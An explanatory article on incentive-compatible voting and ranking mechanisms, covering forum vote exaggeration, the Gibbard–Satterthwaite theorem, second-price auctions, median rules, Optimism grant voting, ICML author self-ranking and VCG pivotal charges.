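# Incentive-compatible voting and ranking: using second-price-style penalties to make votes reflect true valuations

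## Why free votes invite exaggeration, and how a second-price rule removes the gain

Incentive-compatible voting uses voting and ranking rules under which people do best by reporting what they really think. It belongs to mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts with a desired group decision and works back to rules that will lead self-interested people to it. Under most of these rules, a vote carries a charge, uses up part of a limited budget, or lowers the voter's score if it turns out to be inaccurate. Many are modelled on the second-price auction, a sealed-bid auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961.

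Readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum, can easily exaggerate how much they like a post. They cast a normal vote by clicking and a strong vote by clicking and holding. According to the guide by jimrandomh and other users, a reader with 1,000 karma (the points that users give to one another's posts) adds 2 points with a normal vote and 6 with a strong one. If such a reader mildly likes a post and wants more people to see it, a strong vote adds three times as many points and takes only a moment longer to cast. A second reader with the same karma, who thinks the post is the best of the year, also adds 6. The total rises by 12, and nobody can tell from it that one of the two readers liked the post only mildly.

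A *valuation* is how much an outcome is worth to a voter, measured in the same unit as any charges. A rule is *incentive-compatible* if a voter does best under it by reporting honestly. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is at least as good for a voter as any other, whatever the other voters do. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each voter, in which no voter can gain by changing only their own strategy.

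The last two differ in what a voter must assume about other voters. A voter can ignore everyone else if honesty is a dominant strategy, but if it is only an equilibrium, honesty is a best choice as long as the others are honest too. The same rule may also have other equilibria in which nobody is honest. On the forum, the dominant strategy for a reader who only wants the post as high as possible is to cast the strongest vote every time.

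### How far a free vote drifts from the truth

Even voters who want a decent post to get a decent score, rather than the maximum, can gain by exaggerating. In *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, Renault and Trannoy (2011) analyzed a rule that averages votes between 0 and 1 when each voter has an ideal result in mind. Let t be a voter's ideal, w the voter's weight in the average, and S what everyone else's votes contribute to it. The voter's best vote is (t − S)/w, cut off at 0 and 1. With this vote, the voter tries to close the whole gap between S and t.

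Suppose a post's score is the average of ten votes, and one voter thinks it deserves 0.6. If the other nine vote 0.5 on average, an honest vote of 0.6 brings the score to 0.51, while a vote of 1 brings it to 0.55, which is closer to what the voter wants. A vote between 0 and 1 is best for this voter only if the others average between about 0.56 and 0.67. With a thousand voters, that range narrows to between 0.5996 and 0.6006. In a large group, nearly everyone whose ideal differs from the prevailing result therefore does best by voting 0 or 1, and Renault and Trannoy find that voters typically do this in equilibrium.

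Their real-world evidence is a French training tax. Firms have to pay it but can divide the money among teaching institutions as they like, so the outcome is a weighted average of the firms' choices. Firms typically give everything to a single institution, especially if they are small. That fits the prediction, though a firm might also do this because it knows only one school or dislikes paperwork.

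In theory, exaggeration distorts the result less than one might expect, because extreme votes in opposite directions partly cancel. When true opinions average one half, the equilibrium result in a large population stays within roughly 0.2 of that figure. People may also exaggerate less than theory predicts. A 2010 experiment by Marchese and Montefiori, which Renault and Trannoy describe as the first on this rule, found no strong misrepresentation and a result between those expected from sincere and fully strategic voting.

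A finer scale does little to prevent exaggeration in large elections, though designers sometimes offer one in the hope that voters with moderate feelings will use the middle of it. When there are many voters and several candidates, strategic voters who can express intensity overstate it, according to *Overstating*, so elections under different voting rules have the same set of equilibria. A later paper, *Preference Intensity Representation*, shows that two rules that add up points are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, up to a change of scale. Extremal ballots are those that neither resemble an abstention nor amount to a mixture of other ballots. A ballot on which voters grade every candidate from 0 to 10 therefore works like one that offers only 0 and 10. The equivalence fails in small electorates, where voters need not overstate, but even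 there extra grades do not much alter which candidates can win.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A better way of counting free votes will not solve the problem in general. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings of the options without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, then either a single voter dictates the result or there is some situation in which a voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking.

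Even in a small committee, a member can get a better result by voting dishonestly. Five members each vote for one of three posts, A, B or C, to win a prize, and C wins ties because it is the oldest. Two members vote for B and two for C. The fifth prefers A to B and B to C. If the fifth member honestly votes for A, B and C tie and C wins, which is that member's worst result. If the fifth member votes for B instead, B wins three to two. Other counting methods remove this incentive to vote dishonestly but create different ones.

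Nisan points out in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that an ordinary majority vote between two options is incentive-compatible, because a voter can do no better than vote for the side they prefer. But a majority vote records only which side each person is on, so it can't distinguish a reader who mildly likes a post from one who loves it. Adding up stated intensities would capture that difference but give voters a reason to exaggerate again.

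The theorem also depends on its ban on chance. If a committee draws one ballot at random and obeys it, nobody has a reason to lie, but all the other ballots are ignored. Gibbard (1977) treated rules of this kind separately in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. The theorem shows that every rule it covers has at least one situation in which a voter gains by lying, but it doesn't show how often such situations arise or how easily a voter would notice one.

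Replacing rankings with points or stars does not help either. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a broader theorem about "game forms", procedures in which people choose any kind of action and their actions determine an outcome. Under that theorem, only a trivial procedure can guarantee every participant a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. Marks out of ten, clicks and held-down buttons are all actions, so the theorem covers them.

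Payments offer a way around the theorem, which assumes that voters may rank outcomes in any order. Once a rule can charge voters, an outcome consists of a decision and what each person pays, and everyone prefers to pay less for the same decision. The usual model also takes a person's overall benefit to be their valuation of the decision minus their payment. *Mechanisms with Payments*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the theorem does not apply under this restriction, and that the restriction also makes benefits comparable between people. Nisan describes money as a yardstick, because willingness to pay shows how much a voter prefers one post to another, while a ranking shows only which one they prefer.

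### Vickrey's auction

Charging people is not enough by itself, because the wrong charge leads them to misreport in a different way. Nisan begins with two rules for selling a single item by sealed bids. If the highest bidder gets the item free, everyone bids an enormous amount, exaggerating as they do in the forum. If the highest bidder pays their own bid, everyone bids less than the item is worth to them. A bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 10 gains nothing by winning. They would do better to bid just above the strongest rival, but they don't know that rival's bid.

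In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey calculated how much bidders underbid when the winner pays their own bid and each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each of N bidders bids (N − 1)/N of their true value, so two bidders each bid half their value and ten each bid nine tenths. A site that charged readers the full stated strength of every successful vote would also lead them to understate their votes. It could not simply scale the votes back up, because the right correction depends on how many people take part and what they expect of one another.

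In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose again that a bidder values the item at 10. If the highest rival bid is 7, an honest bid of 10 wins at a price of 7, for a gain of 3. A bid of 13 also wins at 7, for the same gain. If the highest rival bid is 12, a bid of 13 wins at a price of 12 and the bidder loses 2, while an honest bid would have lost the auction and cost nothing. Underbidding can also hurt the bidder. If the highest rival bid is 9, a bid of 8 loses the item, while an honest bid would have won it for a gain of 1.

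| Strongest rival bid | Gain from bidding 8 | Gain from bidding 10 (honest) | Gain from bidding 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The honest column is never worse than the others, and this is true in general. If the bidder's value is v and the highest rival bid is p, winning brings v − p and losing brings 0, so the bidder gains by winning only when p is below v. A bid of b wins when p is below b, so bidding v wins in exactly those cases. A different bid changes the result only when p falls between b and v, and every such change leaves the bidder worse off. Because this is true for every p, the bidder doesn't need to predict the other bids, and honesty is a dominant strategy.

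The argument works because a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay. Nisan proves that every incentive-compatible rule with payments has this feature. Given everyone else's reports, each possible result must have a fixed price for each participant that their own report cannot change, and the rule must pick the result that is best for the participant at those prices. A first test of a proposed voting rule is therefore whether changing one person's vote can change that person's payment while the result and everyone else's votes stay the same. If it can, honesty is not a dominant strategy.

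Vickrey considered selling at the third-highest bid and rejected the idea. Under that rule, a bidder who values the item at 10 and faces rival bids of 12 and 7 would lose by bidding honestly, but could bid 13, win, and pay 7, for a gain of 3. Bidders would therefore bid above their values, by an amount that depends on their guesses about one another. The second-highest bid is the right price because it is the exact amount the winner had to beat. It is also what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have had it. The pivotal charge applies this idea to votes by making each voter pay for the loss their report imposes on the others.

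Vickrey also saw a practical benefit in the second-price rule. A bidder only has to work out what the item is worth to him, without studying the competition as he would under a pay-your-bid rule. Similarly, a voter doesn't have to check the current score before deciding how strongly to vote.

### What a misreport costs

The proof shows that lying never helps, but not how much it hurts. That depends on where the rival bid is likely to fall. The simplest assumption is that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

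A bidder with value v who reports b then wins with probability b. The expected value of what the bidder wins is v times b. When the bidder does win, the rival bid lies somewhere between 0 and b, and so the price averages b/2. Multiplying that average price by the probability of paying it gives an expected payment of b²/2. The expected gain is

vb − b²/2.

Its slope with respect to b is v − b, which is positive while the report is below the true value and negative above it. The gain is therefore highest at b = v, where it equals v²/2. Subtracting the gain from any other report gives the cost of misreporting:

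v²/2 − (vb − b²/2) = (v − b)²/2.

If a voter's true value is 0.6, reporting it honestly gives an expected payoff of 0.18. Reporting 0.7 lowers the payoff to 0.175, a loss of under 3 percent. Reporting the maximum of 1 is an error four times as large, and it lowers the payoff to 0.10, a loss of 44 percent and sixteen times as large. Reporting 0.2 also gives 0.10, because the formula treats overstatement and understatement alike.

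With this shape, voters who are unsure of their valuations, or who round to the nearest tenth, lose very little, and the rule heavily penalizes only the gross exaggeration that spoils a free vote. The drawback is that voters have little reason to be careful. Someone who could refine a rough 0.7 to an exact 0.6 by rereading the post would gain only 0.005, so most readers would reasonably not bother.

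The square in the payment follows from the requirement that reports be honest. Nisan derives the expected payment that honest reporting requires when a person's chance of winning rises with the report and a report of zero wins nothing and pays nothing. This payment is the report times the chance of winning, minus the area under the chance-of-winning curve up to that report. If the chance of winning equals the report b, the expected payment is b² − b²/2, which is again b²/2. Any rule in which influence grows in proportion to a vote's stated strength must therefore charge, on average, half the square of that strength to remove any gain from lying. Quadratic voting also uses a squared cost, and one of the standard proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts, uses a squared loss.

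If the rival bid follows some other pattern, honesty is still a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other report, but the expected loss from lying changes. A misreport hurts the bidder only when the price falls between the report and the true value. If rival bids never exceed 0.1, a bidder with a value of 0.6 loses nothing by reporting 1, and so has no incentive to report 0.6 instead. A designer who wants the penalty to operate over the whole scale can draw the price at random between 0 and 1 instead of taking it from a rival, and the calculation above then applies exactly.

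### The assumptions

The calculation subtracts a payment from a valuation, which makes sense only if both are in the same unit. Suppose a voter regards each unit of payment as a loss of k units of value. Winning is worthwhile whenever the value v exceeds k times the payment p, so the best report is v/k. A voter who minds the charge half as much as the designer assumed will report double the true value, up to the top of the scale. If the charge is in points that mean nothing to the voter, k is zero and the vote is free again. Differences in k between voters are worse than an error common to all of them, because a shared k multiplies every report by the same factor, while unequal ones give more influence to the voters who mind paying least.

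The proof also assumes that bidders know their own values and that those values don't depend on what others know. Vickrey mentions wholesalers who buy goods to resell in the same retail market. For them, estimating an item's value to themselves is much the same as estimating what others would pay. Votes on quality are often like this. A reader who wants to promote accurate posts has reason to reconsider the value of promoting one after learning that three specialists voted it down. The proof therefore applies more securely to votes based on how much a reader enjoys a post than to votes based on whether the reader thinks its claims are true.

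The case for honest bidding also assumes that each bidder acts alone, a condition Vickrey states explicitly. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 9, and the next-highest bidder values it at 4. If everyone bids honestly, the first bidder pays 9. If the second agrees to stay out, the first pays 4, and the two can split the 5 saved. Neither could have gained this by lying alone. Vickrey also worried that a corrupt selling agent might show the second-highest bidder the top bid and arrange a bribe, so that the item sells at the third-highest price. He thought this would be a serious disadvantage of the method if sellers could not prevent it.

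Finally, nobody may control two identities. In an auction, the main risk is that the seller submits a false bid just under the top one. If the top bid is 10 and the next is 7, a false bid of 9.99 raises the price by almost 3. Vickrey proposed having a trustworthy third party collect and certify all the bids before the seller sees any of them. When only one item is for sale, a bidder gains nothing from a second identity, because the extra bid can only raise the price that bidder pays. But a voter can gain from a second account, because votes are added together and the second account pushes the result in the same direction as the first.

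## Deciding what a vote should report, and when no penalty is needed

A second-price charge suits voters who are reporting how much an outcome is worth to them. Forum voters are often reporting something else, and a rule that rewards honest answers to one question can penalize honest answers to another. A designer therefore has to decide what a vote means before setting the charge, and some questions don't need one.

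### Three things a vote can report

A vote can report a valuation. A reader who enjoys the discussion under a post about sleep, and votes to keep the post on the front page for another day, is reporting how much that placement is worth to them. Nobody else can prove them wrong. Rules that suit this kind of vote make people give something up in return for influence. The pivotal charge bills them, and quadratic voting makes them spend from a limited budget.

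A vote can also forecast a later verdict. Suppose a forum's moderators publish a list of the best posts at the end of each month. A reader might give a new post a 70 percent chance of making the list. Once the list is out, the site can score that forecast with a proper scoring rule. One proposal of this type would give more weight to raters whose ratings match moderators' later reviews.

Finally, a vote can report a judgement of quality that nobody will ever verify. For example, a reader may think a post about ancient trade routes is well argued, but no moderator will check and no later event will settle the question. The site can then score the reader's report only by comparing it with other people's reports, as peer prediction does.

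A site runs into trouble when it uses one button for all of these. Suppose it scores every vote against the moderators' monthly list. A reader who loves a post on an obscure subject, but expects the moderators to pass it over, gets a better score by voting it down. The totals then forecast the moderators' taste instead of showing what readers want. Suppose instead that the site charges for influence. A specialist who spots a fatal error in a proof, but doesn't care where the post appears, has a valuation of about zero. Reporting that valuation honestly means not voting, so nobody hears about the error.

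A vote total is hard to interpret when voters are answering different questions, even if there are no charges or scores. A total of zero could come from five readers who upvoted a post because they enjoyed it and five who downvoted it because they think its main claim is false. Giving each question its own button avoids this problem and lets the designer apply a different rule to each.

### Voting towards a target total

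LessWrong's guidance is that an upvote means "I want to see more of this". Some users vote differently. In *do you vote based on what you think total karma should be*, Rafael Harth described usually voting to bring a post's total closer to what it deserves. Harth had strongly downvoted a post but would have weakly upvoted it if its score had been lower. Harth asked whether other users vote this way and whether it was a bad habit.

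A user called jimmy defended voting towards a target score. Jimmy argued that if voters ignore the current score, a post that everyone finds barely worth an upvote gets an enormous total, while a post that half the readers consider extremely important doesn't stand out. If everyone votes towards a target, the total settles at the median of the targets, so it also shows how good people think the post is.

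The claim about the median is only approximately right, because each voter can move the total by only a few points. Take 100 voters with one point each, of whom 60 think a post deserves 100 and 40 think it deserves 0. The median target is 100, but after 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes the total is only 20. With ten times as many voters in the same proportions, the total reaches 100.

Another reply in the thread objected to the median itself. If 45 percent of readers love a post and the other 55 percent find it unremarkable, target voting pulls it down to an unremarkable score. Under the official guidance, the 55 percent would not vote, and the post would score well.

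The most heatedly debated objection to target voting was that it makes the result depend on who votes first. In a separate discussion, *karma votes blind to or accounting for score*, a commenter gave two examples. In one, five people like an article and upvote it regardless of its score, while five others like it but think it deserves no more than 5 points. The article ends at 5 points if the first group votes first, because the second group then abstains, but it ends at 10 if the second group votes first.

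The second example is a crackpot article that 20 people want to downvote, 20 think should stand at exactly zero, and 5 like. If the 5 admirers vote first, some of those who want zero bring the total back to 0, the rest abstain, and the 20 critics then take it to −20. If the critics vote first, those who want zero lift the total to 0, and the admirers then raise it to 5. The final score depends on the order in which the same 45 people vote.

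This happens because a target voter's choice depends on whether the current total is too low, and the answer changes with every vote. Order would stop mattering if target voters kept revising their votes. In the crackpot example, they would end up holding the total at 0 whatever the order. Few people go back to old threads to do this, so one commenter suggested letting users state a target and having the site adjust their votes.

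Voters can also guess wrong about what others will do. One opponent of target voting recalled an election in which a party coalition needed 7 percent of the vote to enter parliament. Friends who preferred the coalition thought it was safe and voted for smaller parties, and the coalition got 6.96 percent.

A member of the LessWrong team, speaking personally, replied that a system that relies on people not being strategic rewards the ones who are. This is a strong point because self-interested voters would use target voting anyway, as Renault and Trannoy showed for averaged votes. A norm against it would mostly restrain people who follow norms. A better solution is to ask each voter for their target, leave out the current score, and combine the targets using a rule that gives voters no reason to misstate them.

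### Replacing the mean with the median

Averaging the ratings does give voters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose nine readers rate a post out of 5 and their ratings average 2. A tenth reader who thinks the post deserves 3.5 would raise the mean to 2.15 by rating it 3.5, but to 2.3 by rating it 5.

Now suppose the site shows the median, which is the middle rating when all the ratings are in order, and the nine ratings are four 1s, one 2 and four 3s. If the tenth reader gives 3.5, the two middle ratings are 2 and 3, and the site shows the lower one, 2. It still shows 2 if they give 5. A median depends on how many ratings lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are, so a reader who is already above it can't raise it by exaggerating. They can only move it by rating below it, which moves it further from their ideal.

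Many sites take the midpoint of the two middle ratings when the number of ratings is even, which again gives voters a reason to exaggerate. With the same nine ratings, a reader who thinks the post deserves 2.5 gets a result of 2.25 by rating it 2.5, but a result of 2.5 by rating it 3. To avoid this, the designer should always take the lower of the two middle ratings, or always the higher.

The argument for honesty requires *single-peaked* preferences. Each voter must have one result they like best, and of any two results on the same side of it, they must prefer the nearer one. Most people who have a fair score in mind probably meet this condition. A reader doesn't meet it if they want a post either at the top of the page or so low that its author rewrites it, and think a middling score is the worst result. That reader might honestly prefer a 5 and still do better by rating the post 1. Because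 single-peaked preferences exclude some rankings of the results, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out a rule under which voters never gain by lying.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules have this property, among those that ask each of n voters only for their ideal point on a line and treat all voters alike. Under such a rule, honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone with single-peaked preferences exactly when the result is the median of the n reported ideals and n + 1 fixed values, called phantom votes, which the designer chooses in advance. If n is odd, placing half of the phantoms at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median of the reported ideals.

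Spreading the phantoms out gives minorities more influence on the result. Suppose 20 readers score a post on a scale from 0 to 1, and nine want a score of 1 while eleven want 0. The ordinary median is 0. With 21 phantoms spaced evenly from 0 to 1, the median of all 41 values is 0.45, which is also the share of readers who love the post. Nobody can gain by lying under either version, so a designer who doesn't want a post that 45 percent of readers love to score 0 can spread out the phantoms instead of going back to the mean.

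A median doesn't reflect how strongly voters feel. If the four readers who gave the post a 3 had given it a 5, the mean of the nine ratings would have risen from 2 to about 2.9, but the median would have stayed at 2. Spreading the phantoms changes how much a minority counts, but voters still can't report how much they mind missing their ideal. Five readers who slightly prefer a low score count for more than four who care a great deal about a high one. To account for that difference, the site has to attach a penalty to influence.

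A median also leads readers to report the score they want the post to get, which may not be the score they think it deserves. An author's friend who wants the post to score 5 will report 5 even if they think it deserves less, and a median can't correct for that.

### Mean, median and quadratic voting at Optimism

Optimism, a blockchain network, has used these rules to divide retroactive grants among projects that have already proved useful. The voters are a selected group called badgeholders. The first round used quadratic voting, the second used the mean, and the third and fourth used variants of the median. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares the three rules by proof and by simulation, in work partly funded by a grant from the Optimism Foundation.

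Their proofs show a different weakness in each rule. In the version of quadratic voting they studied, a voter's influence on a project is the square root of the votes they give it, so putting 100 votes on one project adds 10 to its score. Two voters with different favourites can agree to split their 100 votes evenly between the two projects. Each project then gains about 14.1, which is 41 percent more than if each voter had backed only their own favourite.

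If a round averages only the amounts from voters who gave a project something, opponents can lower its mean by giving it a tiny amount. Two such opponents would cut the mean of a project with eight supporters by about a fifth. Averaging over all voters, including those who gave zero, prevents this.

The same trick can distort the median more than the mean when opinion is split. If four voters give a project 0 and four give it 100, the mean and the median are both 50. One more vote of 0 lowers the mean to 44.4 and the median to 0. Counting all the zeros doesn't help much, because in a round with hundreds of projects most voters give most projects nothing, so the median could be zero for almost every project.

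The simulation covered 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects, about the size of a real round. Each voter had the same voting power and divided it among the projects according to randomly drawn preferences, which included a few strong favourites. In a "voter attack", voters coordinated to help their favourite projects. In a "project attack", several projects got their supporters to back the whole group. To score the damage, Yu and colleagues squared the change in each project's percentage share, added up the squares, divided by the sum of the squared original shares, and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the attack changed nothing.

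| Rule | Score under voter attack | Score under project attack |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.013 to 0.018 | about 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.4 to 0.5 | 9,050 to 9,250 |
| Median | 0.04 to 0.07 | 9,140 to 9,300 |

Under voter attacks, the median did roughly ten times better than the mean, as expected, because it ignores extreme ratings. Yu and colleagues tentatively recommend quadratic voting because its scores were lowest in both columns.

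The project-attack column is weak evidence for that recommendation, because the attacks differed from rule to rule. Under quadratic voting, the colluders split their votes evenly. Under the mean and the median, they put almost everything on the projects they were helping and 0.01 on each of the others. The published formulas for the mean and median attacks also replace the other voters' honest votes with 0.01, while the quadratic formula leaves those votes unchanged. A score near 9,200 is roughly what would result if four of the 374 projects took nearly all the money, and a small group of colluders could not achieve that under a median. The simulation also used a plain median, although Optimism added a quorum in the third round and minimum and maximum thresholds in the fourth.

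Moulin's guarantee would not have protected these rounds in any case, because it applies only when a group chooses one point on one line. Optimism divided a fixed sum in proportion to each project's median, so a badgeholder who cared about one project could increase its share by rating all the others low. The same problem arises on a forum where posts compete for ten places on the front page. Using the median removes voters' reason to exaggerate when rating a post they favor, but they can still help that post by marking down its rivals.

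### Asking authors to rank their own work

Authors often know which of their papers is best, but they would inflate any score they gave themselves. The statistician Weijie Su's *isotonic mechanism* avoids this without a penalty by asking them only for a ranking. An author who submits several papers to a conference ranks them before the reviews arrive. The organisers then adjust the review scores to agree with the ranking, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible.

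Suppose four papers get review scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third paper above the second. The scores of 7 and 4 contradict that ranking, so both become 5.5. The other two scores and the total do not change. If the reviews had agreed with the ranking, no score would have changed.

*A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* (Su, 2022) proves that an author maximizes their expected benefit by ranking their papers honestly if three conditions hold. The author must know the true order of the papers. The errors in the review scores must be independent draws from the same distribution. The author's benefit must be the sum, over all their papers, of a function of the score that never falls as the score rises and is convex, meaning each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. The paper also shows that only questions made up of comparisons between papers keep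 every such author honest, so no useful question works for an author with only one paper.

Convexity matters because a false ranking tends to average scores together. Suppose an author has one excellent paper and two borderline ones, and reviewers score them accurately at 9, 5 and 5. An honest ranking leaves the scores alone, but ranking the excellent paper last changes all three to 6.33. If the author's benefit is the sum of the squared scores, the honest ranking yields 131 and the false one about 120. But if the conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6, and the author only wants as many acceptances as possible, the false ranking is better because it gets all three papers accepted instead of one.

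Zhang, Schoenebeck and Su (2023), in *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review*, raised this objection and argued that many authors do want as many papers accepted as possible. Su had defended convexity by arguing that a best-paper award is worth far more to an author than an ordinary acceptance. That defence is plausible for papers near the top but not for those near the acceptance line. Wen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, accordingly apply the method to awards.

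As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues propose reviewing an author's papers in the order the author gives. In the simplest version, reviewers read each paper only if the conference accepted the one before it. After the first rejection, the conference rejects the rest unread, so an author who puts a weak paper first risks having stronger ones rejected. Ranking the papers honestly is then optimal even for an author who cares only about the number of acceptances. In simulations based on data from another conference, the method reduced reviewing work by about 20 percent. However, a good paper can be rejected because reviewers misjudged the one before it.

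### The ICML trials

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has tested author rankings since 2023. In the first trial, the researchers told authors that their rankings would not affect any decision. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers. The researchers picked one review score at random for each paper, adjusted it to fit the ranking, and checked how well it predicted the average of the paper's other scores. If several coauthors had ranked a paper, the researchers averaged the adjusted scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 23 percent, from 2.57 to 1.97. Both errors include the noise in the other reviewers' scores, so the proportional gain in accuracy is probably larger.

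The rankings also predicted citations. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the papers that authors had ranked highest received on average twice as many citations over 16 months as those they had ranked lowest. Authors had put 17 of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations at the top of their lists. Citations partly reflect how hard authors promote their favourites, though the pattern held after the researchers controlled for several other explanations.

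All of this evidence comes from authors whose reports had no consequences. In the 2023 survey, only 59 percent said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it counted. Later trials collected rankings for 2,184 papers in 2024 and 3,171 in 2025.

ICML 2026 was the first to give the rankings consequences, and its organisers kept them small. They calculate the gap between each paper's adjusted score and its review score, and sort papers into a few categories by its size. The area chairs, who oversee the reviews, see the category but not whether the author's ranking raised or lowered the score. They can recruit another reviewer or re-examine the reviews. Ranking is optional, and an author who declares all their papers equally good leaves the scores unchanged.

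Su's proof does not fully cover this policy. The organisers average coauthors' adjusted scores because that reduced the error most in 2023, but Su and colleagues had noted that simple averaging does not guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. Two other ways of combining coauthors' rankings do guarantee this under certain conditions, and they still cut the error by 21 and 19 percent. The proof also assumes that authors benefit from higher adjusted scores, but at ICML 2026 a large gap brings only extra scrutiny, which could help or hurt.

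In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this use gives authors weaker and less predictable incentives than using the adjusted scores directly in acceptance decisions would. They accept that authors might still favour papers by graduating students, or learn over several years how to game the system. They also take seriously the complaint that the method improves accuracy more for prolific authors, since a longer ranking corrects more errors. Only 24 percent of authors at ICML 2023 had two or more submissions, although 77 percent of papers had at least one such author. When they wrote in May, a randomized experiment on the effect of ranking length was under way at ICML 2026, and they expected to report findings later in the year.

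## Charging voters for how much they change the result

To choose the result with the highest total value to its users, a site has to add up their valuations instead of taking a median. The pivotal charge keeps voters honest about their valuations by billing each one for the loss their vote imposes on everyone else.

### A vote on pinning a post

Suppose three users vote on whether to pin a post to the top of a forum. Pinning it is worth 5 points to Ana and 4 to Ben, but Cal would give up 7 points to prevent it. If all three report honestly, the total is +2 and the site pins the post.

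To work out Ana's charge, the site removes her vote and counts again. Ben's 4 and Cal's −7 add up to −3, so without Ana the site would not have pinned the post. Her vote leaves the other two worse off by a total of 3, so she pays 3. The site calculates the other charges the same way.

| User | Valuation of pinning | Total of the other two | Result without this user | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
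| Ana | +5 | −3 | Not pinned | 3 |
| Ben | +4 | −2 | Not pinned | 2 |
| Cal | −7 | +9 | Pinned | 0 |

Ana gains 5 and pays 3, so she comes out 2 ahead. She would still pay 3 if she reported 4 or 400, because her charge depends only on the other two votes. If she reported less than 3, the site would not pin the post and she would miss the gain of 2.

Cal could stop the site from pinning the post by reporting anything below −9. If Cal reports −12, the total falls to −3, and Ana and Ben together lose 9. Cal therefore pays 9 to avoid a loss of 7, and would have done better by being honest.

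The economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves each worked out this kind of charge in the early 1970s, without knowing of each other's work or of Vickrey's. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) largely brought the idea to voting. It gives Clarke the main credit and remarks that his difficult writing style had helped to keep the idea obscure. Tideman and Tullock describe each voter as having an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". A voter pays nothing unless their vote changes the result, in which case they pay the other voters' net loss.

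### The general formula

The same method works for any number of possible results. Let v(x) be a voter's true valuation of result x, and let O(x) be the sum of the valuations that all the other voters report for it. Without this voter, the site would choose the result with the largest O(x). Call that result a. With the voter's report included, it chooses the result with the largest overall total. Call that one x*. The voter's charge is

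O(a) − O(x*).

For Ana, outcome a is leaving the post unpinned, which is worth 0 to the others, and outcome x* is pinning it, which is worth −3 to them. Ana's charge is 0 − (−3) = 3.

Subtracting the charge from the voter's valuation gives what the voter ends up with:

v(x*) + O(x*) − O(a).

The voter can't affect O(a), which depends only on other people's reports, and so wants the site to choose whichever result makes v(x) + O(x) largest. The site picks the result with the largest total of reported valuations, and if the voter reports honestly, that total is v(x) + O(x). A false report can therefore leave the voter worse off but never better off. This is true whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

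Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG. In an auction of a single item, it reduces to Vickrey's second-price rule. Groves's more general version replaces O(a) with any amount that doesn't depend on the voter's own report, and the proof still works. Refunds rely on the freedom to choose this amount.

A designer has few alternatives to the VCG charge. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives a version of a theorem by Bengt Holmström. If the possible valuations form a connected range that includes zero, VCG is the only rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy, always picks the result with the highest total value, and neither charges nor pays losing bidders.

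Adding up valuations also settles votes that majority rule can't. Tideman and Tullock give an example with three voters and three options, with valuations in dollars.

| Voter | Option A | Option B | Option C | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 90 | 80 | 70 | |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each option loses a majority vote to another. A wins because it has the highest total value. Without voter 1, C would have won with 70 against 40 for A, so voter 1 pays the difference, 30. Without voter 3, B would have won with 80 against 50 for A, so voter 3 also pays 30.

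### Charging for a place in a ranking

A forum mostly decides what order to show posts in. Readers can report how much each view of a post is worth to them, and the site can treat each possible order as a separate result.

Suppose the top slot gets 100 views a day and the second slot gets 40. The reports of all readers but one add up to a value of 3 per view for post X and 2 per view for post Y. These readers get a total daily value of 3 × 100 + 2 × 40 = 380 if X is on top, and 2 × 100 + 3 × 40 = 320 if Y is. Moving Y to the top would reduce that total by 60.

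The remaining reader cares only about Y and values it at 2 per view. The top slot would give Y 60 more views, worth 120 to this reader. That is more than the 60 in value the others would lose, so the site puts Y on top and charges the reader 60.

If the reader valued Y at only 0.5 per view, the extra views would be worth 30. If the reader reported this honestly, X would stay on top and the reader would pay nothing. Claiming a value above 1 per view would move Y up, but the reader would still be charged 60 for views worth 30 to them.

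In a longer ranking, the reader pays separately for each step up. Suppose three slots get 100, 40 and 20 views, and the other readers value the posts in them at 3, 2 and 1 per view. Moving the bottom post to second place gives it 20 more views, and for each one the reader pays the others' loss, 2 − 1 = 1. Moving it from second place to the top adds 60 views at 3 − 1 = 2 each, so the reader pays 20 + 120 = 140 for both steps. A reader who values the post at 1.5 per view would pay for the first step but not the second, and an honest report puts the post in second place.

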